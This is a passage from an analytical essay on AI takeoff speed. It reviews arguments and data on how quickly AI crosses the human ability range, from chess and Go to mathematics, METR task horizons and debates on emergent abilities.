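She also explains why people would vary in intelligence no matter how hard brains are to improve. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them over time. If much of the variation in intelligence comes from such mutations, its size depends on the balance between mutation and selection, and doesn't show how hard it is to design a better brain. Grace allows an exception if the harm done by a single mutation is closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly cleverer person.

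If she is right, the similarity between human brains isn't evidence for either a sudden crossing or a slow one. The objection applies better to some kinds of AI than to others. Developers often train several models of different sizes on much the same design, so they have something like a yard of rocket cars. If a model falls short of the best people only because it is too small or has had too little training, improving it may take little more than money. If the design lacks something, developers are in the amateur's position, and they can't infer from the narrow range of human brain designs how long it will take to find the missing part.

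### A very wide human range

By 2017 Alexander had changed his mind about the scale that puts all humans close together. Grace had shown him that chess programs took decades to go from beginner to world-champion level, and he tried to reconcile that with Yudkowsky's picture in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He liked the explanation based on mutations but thought it was incomplete. The gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed to him so large that the gap between an average person and Einstein should be trivial by comparison.

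One alternative Alexander offers is that most people can use only a fraction of their brain's power on a task like chess. The brain solves hard equations in milliseconds when a person catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander imagines a child whose powerful gaming computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building things from blocks. She builds a calculator out of blocks for her homework, and it does only a couple of operations a second. A bad chess player may be using the brain in a similarly indirect way, while a grandmaster has found a more direct way to use its full power. The human range in chess would then be wide even though people's brains are nearly the same.

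Alexander saw a problem with this explanation. Driving relies on recognising objects and moving around them, which brains evolved to do, so people should all be about equally good at it. But in 2017 he had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst drivers and the best.

Machines may also spend little time at a human level in any single skill. A self-driving car has better reflexes than any person and never gets lost, but it copes badly with ice or with an animal running into the road, so its average performance falls within the range of human drivers. Alexander was surprised that such averages fell within the human range so often. One of his readers had a good answer. People only compare themselves with computers at tasks where both have a chance, and not at compiling spreadsheets, where computers would easily win, or at charming voters, where people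 would.

I take this to be the most damaging of the alternatives for the train image, even though it leaves the speed of progress open.

If intelligence isn't a single scale, AI won't reach the human range on one date. Machines pass people at arithmetic, chess, programming and housework decades apart, and we can't infer much about any one of these skills from the average.

Alexander's boldest suggestion is that Hofstadter was right that the human range is immense. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the weakest humans 50, average people 100 and Einstein 200. If AI takes five years to reach chimpanzee level, it gains four points a year. At that rate it would need another 45 years to match Einstein, and would spend 37.5 of those years within the human range.

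He suggests that human brainpower might be like the size of whales. A bacterium and an elephant differ less in size than two subspecies of blue whale do, because once evolution had produced a way to build very large animals, it could make them larger still.

Alexander saw that a wide human range could be evidence that people have plenty of time or that they have very little. The case for very little is that if evolution covered such a vast distance in so few years, intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design is there. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but is easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. A wide human range therefore slows AI down only if progress across it stays steady, and human evolution is a reason to doubt that it would.

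### From ape to human

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives this evolutionary argument. People are vastly more successful than other hominids in some ways, although little evolutionary time separates them. So evolution seems to have produced a jump in results, "if not in intelligence itself", and AI research might do the same. The argument doesn't rely on comparing the village idiot with Einstein.

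Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the things people excel at. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quotes the reply at length and examines it. A chimpanzee's success has little to do with technology or with passing on knowledge, so simple changes that would greatly improve those skills could go unused for millions of years. Evolution doesn't favor a trait because it will help an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain much less from shared knowledge than the group does. When circumstances change, a skill that hardly mattered can suddenly become important, and it then improves quickly. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

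Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that this explains why evolution found the change late, but not why the change was so powerful. Evolution shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, yet those brains could also build a nuclear reactor. Only a modest number of genetic changes can have accumulated since the split from chimpanzees, so some fairly small change must improve a mind in many fields at once. AI developers could come across a change like that too, whatever they are aiming at.

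Ngo splits Christiano's reply into two claims. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that AI researchers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems. Christiano's reply depends on both, and if they were independent, the chance of both being true would be 15%. Ngo warns that these figures are very rough, and says that writing the essay moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

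He also describes how culture itself could produce a sudden gain. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. The average length of the chain before somebody gets it wrong is

L = 1/(1 − p).

At p = 0.90 the chain is 10 learners long, at 0.95 it is 20, and at 0.99 it is 100. Even without a sudden change in its brain, an animal that got steadily better at copying would gain very little for a long time and then, over the last few percentage points, start to keep almost everything its ancestors discovered.

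Ngo's doubts about AI researchers rest partly on the field's history. Researchers largely gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, their 1969 book on the limits of simple ones, and neural networks later became the basis of modern AI. Researchers also understand little of how trained networks work inside, so they may not notice which general idea a network lacks. And they can only train for what they can measure, which may leave out something important, as evolution did. A reader in the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* thought this missed the main difference, which is that people optimise for usefulness, whereas evolution selected only weakly for culture because culture did little for fitness in the short run.

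### Knowledge that dies with the learner

Another reply, from Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, is that the human leap had more to do with what people learned from each other than with better brains. Evolution is an outer process that selects genomes, while each animal's brain is an inner process that learns during its lifetime. For each step of the outer process, the inner one starts from scratch, takes billions of learning steps and is then deleted. For most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned died with it.

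Once people could pass on enough of what they knew, each generation started where the last one had finished. Progress then became far faster, even though brains had not suddenly become much better at learning. This account fits the timing, since people with essentially modern brains lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. It also fits tests in which toddlers clearly beat chimpanzees only at social tasks.

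A language model trains on an enormous amount of human writing from the beginning, so it can't later make the leap that humans made by discovering culture.

This is a strong objection to forecasting AI progress directly from the history of apes, but it doesn't rule out a leap of another kind. If somebody found a much better way for machines to learn, the new machine could start with all the written knowledge that people took thousands of years to build up. Copies of one AI might also share what they learn far more completely than people can. In human history, a small biological change had vast consequences only after a very long delay, which may not recur with AI.

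### A brain-like design

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, expects a new kind of AI that works more like a brain to reach superintelligence very quickly once somebody finds the right learning algorithm. He thinks language models will never reach it.

His evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly the same structure, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm. The instructions for building it must fit in a rather small genome. Yet humans used this same design, without modification, to invent farming, computers and rockets.

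The numbers he attaches to this are extreme.

- The work needed to get from the first impressive version to superintelligence might be 0 to 30 person-years. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, which allows millions.
- The time between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence would be two years at most. It could be close to zero, if a single training run passes both points in the same week.
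- Training would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. Byrnes puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 operations, so this means about 2 × 10^22.

The last figure is half a million times lower than Cotra's lowest anchor, which is based on a human lifetime. Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card would be enough to run such an AI at human speed, and perhaps to train it.

Byrnes expects no long stop at human level because of how a brain-like AI would learn, not because of where Einstein stands on a scale of intelligence. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing, which makes them useful quickly but leaves it unclear how they would get far beyond that level. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. Byrnes compares this to the children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created their own sign language. He also compares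 it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but making it far better than any person then took very little more.

A new kind of AI would also attract little attention until it did something existing language models couldn't. By then, Byrnes argues, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. Cruder versions would exist before that, and a mouse-level machine might well be among them, but they would look like toys and hardly anyone outside the laboratory would care.

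He makes a fair demand of people who expect a slower crossing, which is that they name something that would let the new AI do impressive work but keep it from becoming superhuman for years, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He thinks the obstacle can't be a lack of computing power, copies or thinking speed, because these are all easy to increase.

### Where the first version would run

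Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, answered the challenge in a comment on the essay by pointing to the efficiency of the algorithm. The first versions of a brain-like AI might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain to match top experts, while already beating people at some specific tasks. Developers would then spend a long time reducing the compute needed. He expects somebody to use a huge cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

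He also doubts that a simple core implies quick progress. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but it took many years of research to get from that core to present systems. Developers could also add imitation of human writing to a brain-like design, which would make its early versions useful sooner and progress more gradual.

Greenblatt measures Go skill in standard deviations among human players. He places a skilled player 2 above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it, a gap of 5.5. He estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to 4 standard deviations for AlphaZero, so closing the gap would take roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans, so the same gap would take about 40,000 times more.

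How long that lasts depends on how much compute the developers start with. Effective compute for leading models has recently grown about 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, a 30- to 300-fold increase would take about one and a half to two and a half years, and a 40,000-fold increase about four and a half. But if Byrnes is right that a single gaming card can train a human-level AI, a developer could get 300 times as much compute by renting a few hundred of them. So the main disagreement is about how much hardware the first version that works at all will need, which nobody can measure before that version exists.

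The record of language models favours steady improvement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen, and in all three it halves every six to eight months. In a note added to his essay in July 2026, Byrnes replies that people often misread this trend as a long series of small discoveries. To the extent that they are right, he says, it is because language models depend on data and compute in a way that a brain-like AI wouldn't.

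The new design may also resemble current AI more than he expects. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander arranges AI's landmark discoveries as a family tree, from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 and the language-model design of 2017 to the models that reason at length before answering. He then asks how far back the common ancestor of today's chatbots and human-level AI lies. Human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1*, who has worked on models of the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain), expects "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM" (a large language model) rather than a replacement for it. A close relative of present systems would probably be useful in its early versions, which supports Greenblatt's view. It could also run in existing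 data centres from the start, which would help it improve quickly.

Events since 2025 count against Byrnes's view of language models. He expected them to remain everyday aids for researchers, like programming tools, and didn't think they would become good enough to work as autonomous researchers. By August 2026, AI was already completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. This doesn't refute his prediction about brain-like AI, which he thought was probably 5 to 25 years away, but it makes it more likely that language models will help find any such design and will have already changed the world by the time it arrives.

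Byrnes also argues that the core of intelligence might be simple even though nobody has found it yet. He compares it to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote the essay in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that the proof need not be intricate, since many proofs look elegant once somebody has found them.

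## How long machines have taken to cross the human range

Dates are the most direct evidence on whether AI crosses the human range almost at once. Machines have already gone from beginner to champion at several tasks, so one can look up how long they took. One dated achievement is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026. The proof is inelegant. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

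AI Impacts looked at how long machines took to cross the human range on a handful of tasks. For each task, its researchers chose a standard for a human beginner and a standard for the best people, then found the year in which a machine first passed each standard. The crossing time is the time between those two years.

The dates can be rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* starts the crossing in 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated his program on television. The evidence that the program played at beginner level includes a reported fifteen-point rise in IBM's share price when shareholders saw a demonstration. The crossing ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. That makes 38 years, or a little over 33 if Samuel's program took until about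 1961 to reach beginner level.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human. A beginner has an Elo rating of about 800, and the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. A 1957 program played at about 800, according to an unsourced graph by Moravec. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, when Kasparov, the top-rated human, had 2851. AI Impacts uses 2006 as the end date rather than 1997, when Deep Blue won its match, because winning one match doesn't show that the machine was the stronger player overall. Using 1997 would shorten the crossing to 40 years.

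*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses the same method, as does Korzekwa (2020) for the video game StarCraft. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) applies it to sorting photographs into categories. The poker dates come from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that AI Impacts inspired.

| Task | Lower standard passed | Upper standard passed | Years |
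|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956, beginner | 1994, level with the champion | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the top human rating | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987, beginner | 2017, beat the top-ranked player | over 30 |
| Limit poker | 1997, better than average | 2015, unbeatable | 18 |
| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, beat a strong professional | about 20 |
| Image classification | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 |

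Most of these crossings took decades, which is why Alexander gave up the idea that all humans sit close together on the scale. Progress in chess was also steady. Programs gained about 43 Elo points a year while they crossed the human range, which is 2,000 points wide, and about 47 a year over the next fourteen years. (The later ratings come mainly from games between programs, so the comparison is approximate.) The programs kept improving past the human level, as in Bostrom's image of a train that does not stop at Humanville Station. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress between 1984 and 2018.

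### Who counts as a beginner

Image classification looks like the exception, with a crossing of only three years, but that figure depends on human standards that AI Impacts had to make up, because few people sort photographs into a thousand categories as a hobby. For the beginner level, it used the median score of five people who tried the task with five guesses per picture, which was 81%, or a 19% error rate. The upper standard was a single annotator who had studied the categories and got 5.1% of the pictures wrong. The neural network AlexNet beat the first standard in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and a Microsoft network beat the second in 2015 with 4.5%.

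The five testers scored between 74% and 89%. If the lowest score had been the standard, AI would have matched it in 2011 and taken four years to cross the human range. With the highest score as the standard, AI would have matched it in 2014 and taken one year.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses different thresholds again. It counts twice the annotator's error rate as beginner level, the same error rate as average, and half of it as superhuman. By these thresholds, AI went from beginner in 2013 to superhuman in 2017, and the network that AI Impacts counts as better than a trained person in 2015 is only average. The project also mentions that about 6% of the dataset's labels are wrong, which is far more than the difference in error rate between the annotator and the Microsoft network.

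The difference between three years for labelling photographs and 49 for chess probably comes partly from how hard people have tried at each. People have studied chess for centuries, and the best players train from childhood, which has pushed the top of the human range a long way up. Nobody has done that for labelling photographs. If people competed at it professionally, the 2015 network might not have come close to the champion.

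The start and end dates behind the StarCraft figure both have problems. Korzekwa's start date comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and it refers to the original game of 1998. The end date refers to a different game, StarCraft II, in which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, who had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. The result also depends on how fast the program is allowed to issue commands. In October 2019 AlphaStar could defeat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019), but it would have to beat the top 0.2% as well to finish crossing the human range.

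### AlphaGo's jump

In Go, the time machines took to cross the human range is very different if one starts from professionals instead of beginners. Programs were better than beginners by 1987, though David Fotland, a Go programmer whose estimates Grace uses, warns that the early data are poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments. Programs then stayed at amateur level for more than 25 years. In 2013 the best ones still needed a four-stone head start to beat a strong professional.

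AI took about thirty years to cross the amateur range at Go and less than two to cross the professional one. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none with no head start. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, in March 2016, and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Later that year a new version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie.

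Yudkowsky treats AlphaGo as a warning. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argues that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go with very little innovation over earlier AI. Earlier systems can therefore have nearly all of an AI's techniques and still be substantially less capable.

Hardware accounts for some of the jump. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* calls its role critical. DeepMind estimated in 2016 that AlphaGo had a rating of about 2,180 with a single graphics chip, roughly 250 points above the best earlier program, and about 3,140 with 176 chips. Earlier Go programs mostly came from small teams and hobbyists, so much of the apparent leap in technique came from a large company's decision to spend money on the problem.

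AlphaGo's jump was also smaller than it felt. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. Progress then slowed, so an extrapolation made in 2015 would have given a later date, and AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of it. That jump is modest compared with others in the AI Impacts survey of technologies. It still surprised most Go players, who did not hear about the Fan Hui match until January 2016, three months after AlphaGo won it.

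### Mathematics

Most recently, machines have been crossing the human range in mathematics, much faster than they did in chess. In October 2021 OpenAI tested a version of GPT-3 on school word problems, such as how many clips a girl sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The model solved 55% of a sample, while a small group of children aged nine to twelve solved 60% of the same problems.

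| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | 55% on school word problems, slightly below children of nine to twelve |
| July 2024 | 28 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver medal |
| July 2025 | 35 points out of 42 at the Olympiad, a gold medal |
| July 2025 | About 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| August 2026 | Ten major open problems |
| September 2026 | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 |
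| November 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis |

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold medals in 2025 at the Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. By early 2026 basically every leading model could do as well, according to the mathematician Daniel Litt in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4 and solved the last problem in it that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish between strong models.

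Open problems are a harder test because nobody knows the answers in advance. In August 2026, OpenAI published results on ten of them. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that, by OpenAI's estimate, the text its model generated to find these results cost roughly $2,000. Torres mentions another 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The Riemann proof needed far more human help, since Alpöge guided Claude for months.

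*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct the day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it. On the day Alpöge released the proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Williams describes their solution as stronger than the one OpenAI had published in September.

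Famous results could be unrepresentative, so a systematic count is useful. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. That pace is about sixteen times the previous record of four in a full year. Most of the AI results were not lucky counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

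Counts like this depend on accurate records. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The site changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier without anyone updating the list. A ranking by number of mentions is less prone to this error, because people rarely miss a solution to a much-discussed problem.

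### Fast, gradual or both

In mathematics, AI went from the level of schoolchildren to the field's most famous open problem, the Riemann hypothesis, in about five years, roughly a tenth of the time it needed in chess. Starting from Olympiad gold, it took 13 months to reach the ten August results and 16 to reach the Riemann hypothesis. The span is seventy years if one starts in 1956 with the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*.

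This crossing was fast if measured from any starting point after 2020. It was also gradual in one respect, because weaker systems came first at every point. One machine did sums about as well as a ten-year-old, a later one won silver at the Olympiad, and another then won gold. Anyone could have studied the leading models of each year. These stages correspond to levels of human schooling, not to animals, and the later ones lasted about a year. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) describes the same period from a user's point of view, with language models as "toys" in 2024, useful "sometimes" in early autumn 2025, and "holy god" as the entry for early 2026.

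AI's fast progress in mathematics is not good evidence that the most and least able mathematicians are close together on some underlying scale. That inference assumes that developers put in the same effort each year, and they did not. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, as it has recently for leading models, it grew about 140,000-fold in five years. With that much more compute, AI could cross even a very wide range quickly. Mathematics also suits current training methods unusually well, because a computer can check many of the answers.

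It also isn't clear that the crossing is complete. djbinder calls AI superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, which is only part of a mathematician's job. In October 2026 dynomight estimated that AI sped up the whole job by about 50%. It could often do in minutes what used to take hours, but it was still pretty bad at some of the other steps, which include thinking of theorems worth proving, writing things down and reorganising them clearly. The bottom of the range also depends on how mathematical ability is defined. Pocket calculators have been superhuman at multiplication for half a century, but language models were still getting long multiplications wrong a few years ago.

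### Why an ability can seem to appear suddenly

A jump from four famous problems a year to 32 in six months suggests that something changed abruptly inside the models. It need not have, by the same arithmetic that LeCun used to argue that long answers go wrong. If a model gets each of k steps right with probability p, and errors are independent, its chance of getting all of them right is

p^k.

A modest rise in p makes a big difference when k is large.

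| Accuracy per step | Success on ten steps | Success on fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 95% lifts success on the ten-step task from 11% to 60%. On the fifty-step task, the same improvement lifts success only to 8%, and most of the gain comes between 95% and 99%. Someone who tests only the long task will therefore see years of failure followed by a sudden breakthrough, even if accuracy on individual steps rises steadily.

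In 2022 researchers began to argue about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models' scores. In one of their examples, arithmetic, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no multi-digit additions or subtractions right, but the version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better. The paper listed dozens of such cases, which seemed to imply that the next model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

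Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from the scoring. A test that counts only exact answers gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing strict enough scoring rules.

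Later work supports them only in part. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same data and tracked their loss, the measure of how badly they predict text. The loss fell smoothly, but on some tests the models stayed at the level of random guessing until it dropped below a particular value, and then improved. This happened even with scores that give partial credit.

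Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to predict when models will cross some thresholds. If researchers give models a little extra training on a task, the ability appears in smaller models than it otherwise would. The size of this shift lets researchers estimate when models without that training will acquire the ability. In some cases they could predict this for models trained with up to four times as much compute. At the historical growth rate, that gives about a year's notice, provided somebody has thought to test for the ability.

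Calling sudden jumps in ability a "mirage" also goes too far. A proof with one wrong step isn't a proof, and customers won't pay for software that doesn't quite run. A smooth curve helps forecasters, but people who use the results still see all-or-nothing changes.

### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has tried to find a smoother measure. It rates a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures the human's time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish such a task in minutes.

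*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software and research tasks, then ran the models on the same tasks. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 22-fold in the 17 months between o3 and GPT-6 Astra, or one doubling every 3.8 months.

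Ord has proposed a simple model that connects this to the arithmetic of steps. If a model has a constant chance of a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work, its success rate on a task of length t is

2^(−t/T),

where T is its 50% horizon. On an eight-hour task, a model with o3's horizon would succeed about 5% of the time and one with a 40-hour horizon about 87%. An employer who tried AI on day-long jobs in 2025 and gave up would find it suddenly competent in late 2026, although the horizon had been growing exponentially the whole time.

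Even people who study the trend closely have underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and whose biological-anchors forecast relied on brain sizes, guessed in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In March she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours, and she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

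The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra also doubts that the measure makes sense for much longer tasks, because most projects that take a person months consist of smaller jobs that a team can divide up. If AI agents can do the same, a model that reliably manages 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and its horizon would no longer be a very useful measure.

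The trend in METR's time horizons is much more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

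However, a steady doubling in hours may not mean a steady improvement in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between two and thirty minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon could rise quickly through the first range without the model improving very much.

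The tasks are also a narrow sample. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls this an important limitation because all the original tasks involved software or research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projections of METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections partly rely on converting another index into hours, which may explain some of the gap. But it probably doesn't explain all of a 33-fold difference, and real work is messier than a benchmark task.

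METR's own update in November 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

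Developers improve models fastest where a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and much of programming. They have no such check for whether a research question is worth asking, and it may take years to find out.

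## Whether one number can rank machines, animals and people

If an AI can do a week of software work but can't design a useful test for other AIs, it is ahead of most people at the first job and behind METR's staff at the second. Anyone who ranks it above or below a person overall has to decide how much each job counts. Comparing a language model with a mouse raises the same problem in a more extreme form, because each does well at tasks the other can barely do.

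The objection to a single intelligence scale is that scores on many tasks may not rank every pair of minds. Suppose each mind has an ability profile, a list of its scores on n tasks. Mind A dominates mind B if A scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. A then ranks above B whatever the tasks are worth. If each mind outscores the other on at least one task, neither dominates, and the profiles alone do not rank them. Dominance is therefore a partial order, meaning that it can leave some pairs unranked. A single scale needs a total order, in which any two minds are either level or one is above the other.

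As the number of tasks grows, dominance quickly becomes rare. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win each task, with no ties, and the tasks are independent. The chance that one of them wins everything is

2 × (1/2)^n,

which is 12.5% for four tasks and 0.2% for ten. Real abilities often go together, so independence exaggerates the problem. But even if A is so much better that it wins each task with 95% probability, it will win all of fifty independent tasks only 8% of the time.

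Dominance is therefore a demanding test, and failing it is weak evidence that two minds can't be compared. A person doesn't dominate a mouse, because the mouse is better at finding food by smell, yet nearly everyone would call the person more intelligent. The objection becomes serious only if reasonable ways of combining the scores produce different rankings.

### Four tasks and three minds

Here is an invented example, with each task marked out of 100.

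| | Crossing a cluttered room | Finding hidden food | Answering written questions | Writing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 70 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model | 10 | 10 | 95 | 85 |
| Person | 90 | 50 | 70 | 30 |

No row has scores at least as high as another's on every task. To get a single number, one multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Equal weights are an obvious choice. Someone who agrees with Moravec that perception and movement are the hard part of intelligence might instead give the two physical tasks 35% each and the other two 15% each.

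| | Mouse | Language model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| More weight on physical tasks | 56 | 34 | 64 |

The mouse and the model change places, although neither's abilities have changed. If w is the share of the weight on the physical tasks, divided equally between them, the totals are 80w for the mouse, 90 − 80w for the model and 50 + 20w for the person. The mouse overtakes the model when w passes 56%. The person comes first for any w between 40% and 83%, so people who disagree widely about the weights can still agree that the person ranks first.

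Even a plain average weights the tasks, because dividing one task into several tests makes it count for more. Suppose a researcher divides the first task into three tests (a dark room, a room with shelves to climb and a room with narrow gaps), gets the same scores on each as on the original task, and averages all six tests. The mouse now has 50 and the model 37. The result also depends on how the tests are marked. If full marks for software required work five times as hard, the model's 85 might become 17, and the mouse would be ahead even on the original four tasks with equal weights.

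### From Kelly's squirrels to strange intelligence

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of WIRED, made an earlier version of this objection in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He complains that technical people picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, that can always be turned up. If that were right, he argues, we could rank animals as different as a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, and he knows of no evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

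That goes too far, because the phrase has a clear meaning when one mind is better than another at every task. A machine that beat people at all of them would be smarter than people however the tasks were weighted. Kelly doubts that such a machine will exist, because engineers always face trade-offs and a machine that does everything can't match specialised machines at each job. But it only has to beat people, and it may have far more computing power than a human brain. It can also use the specialised machines. A language model that runs a chess program can play chess as well as the program does.

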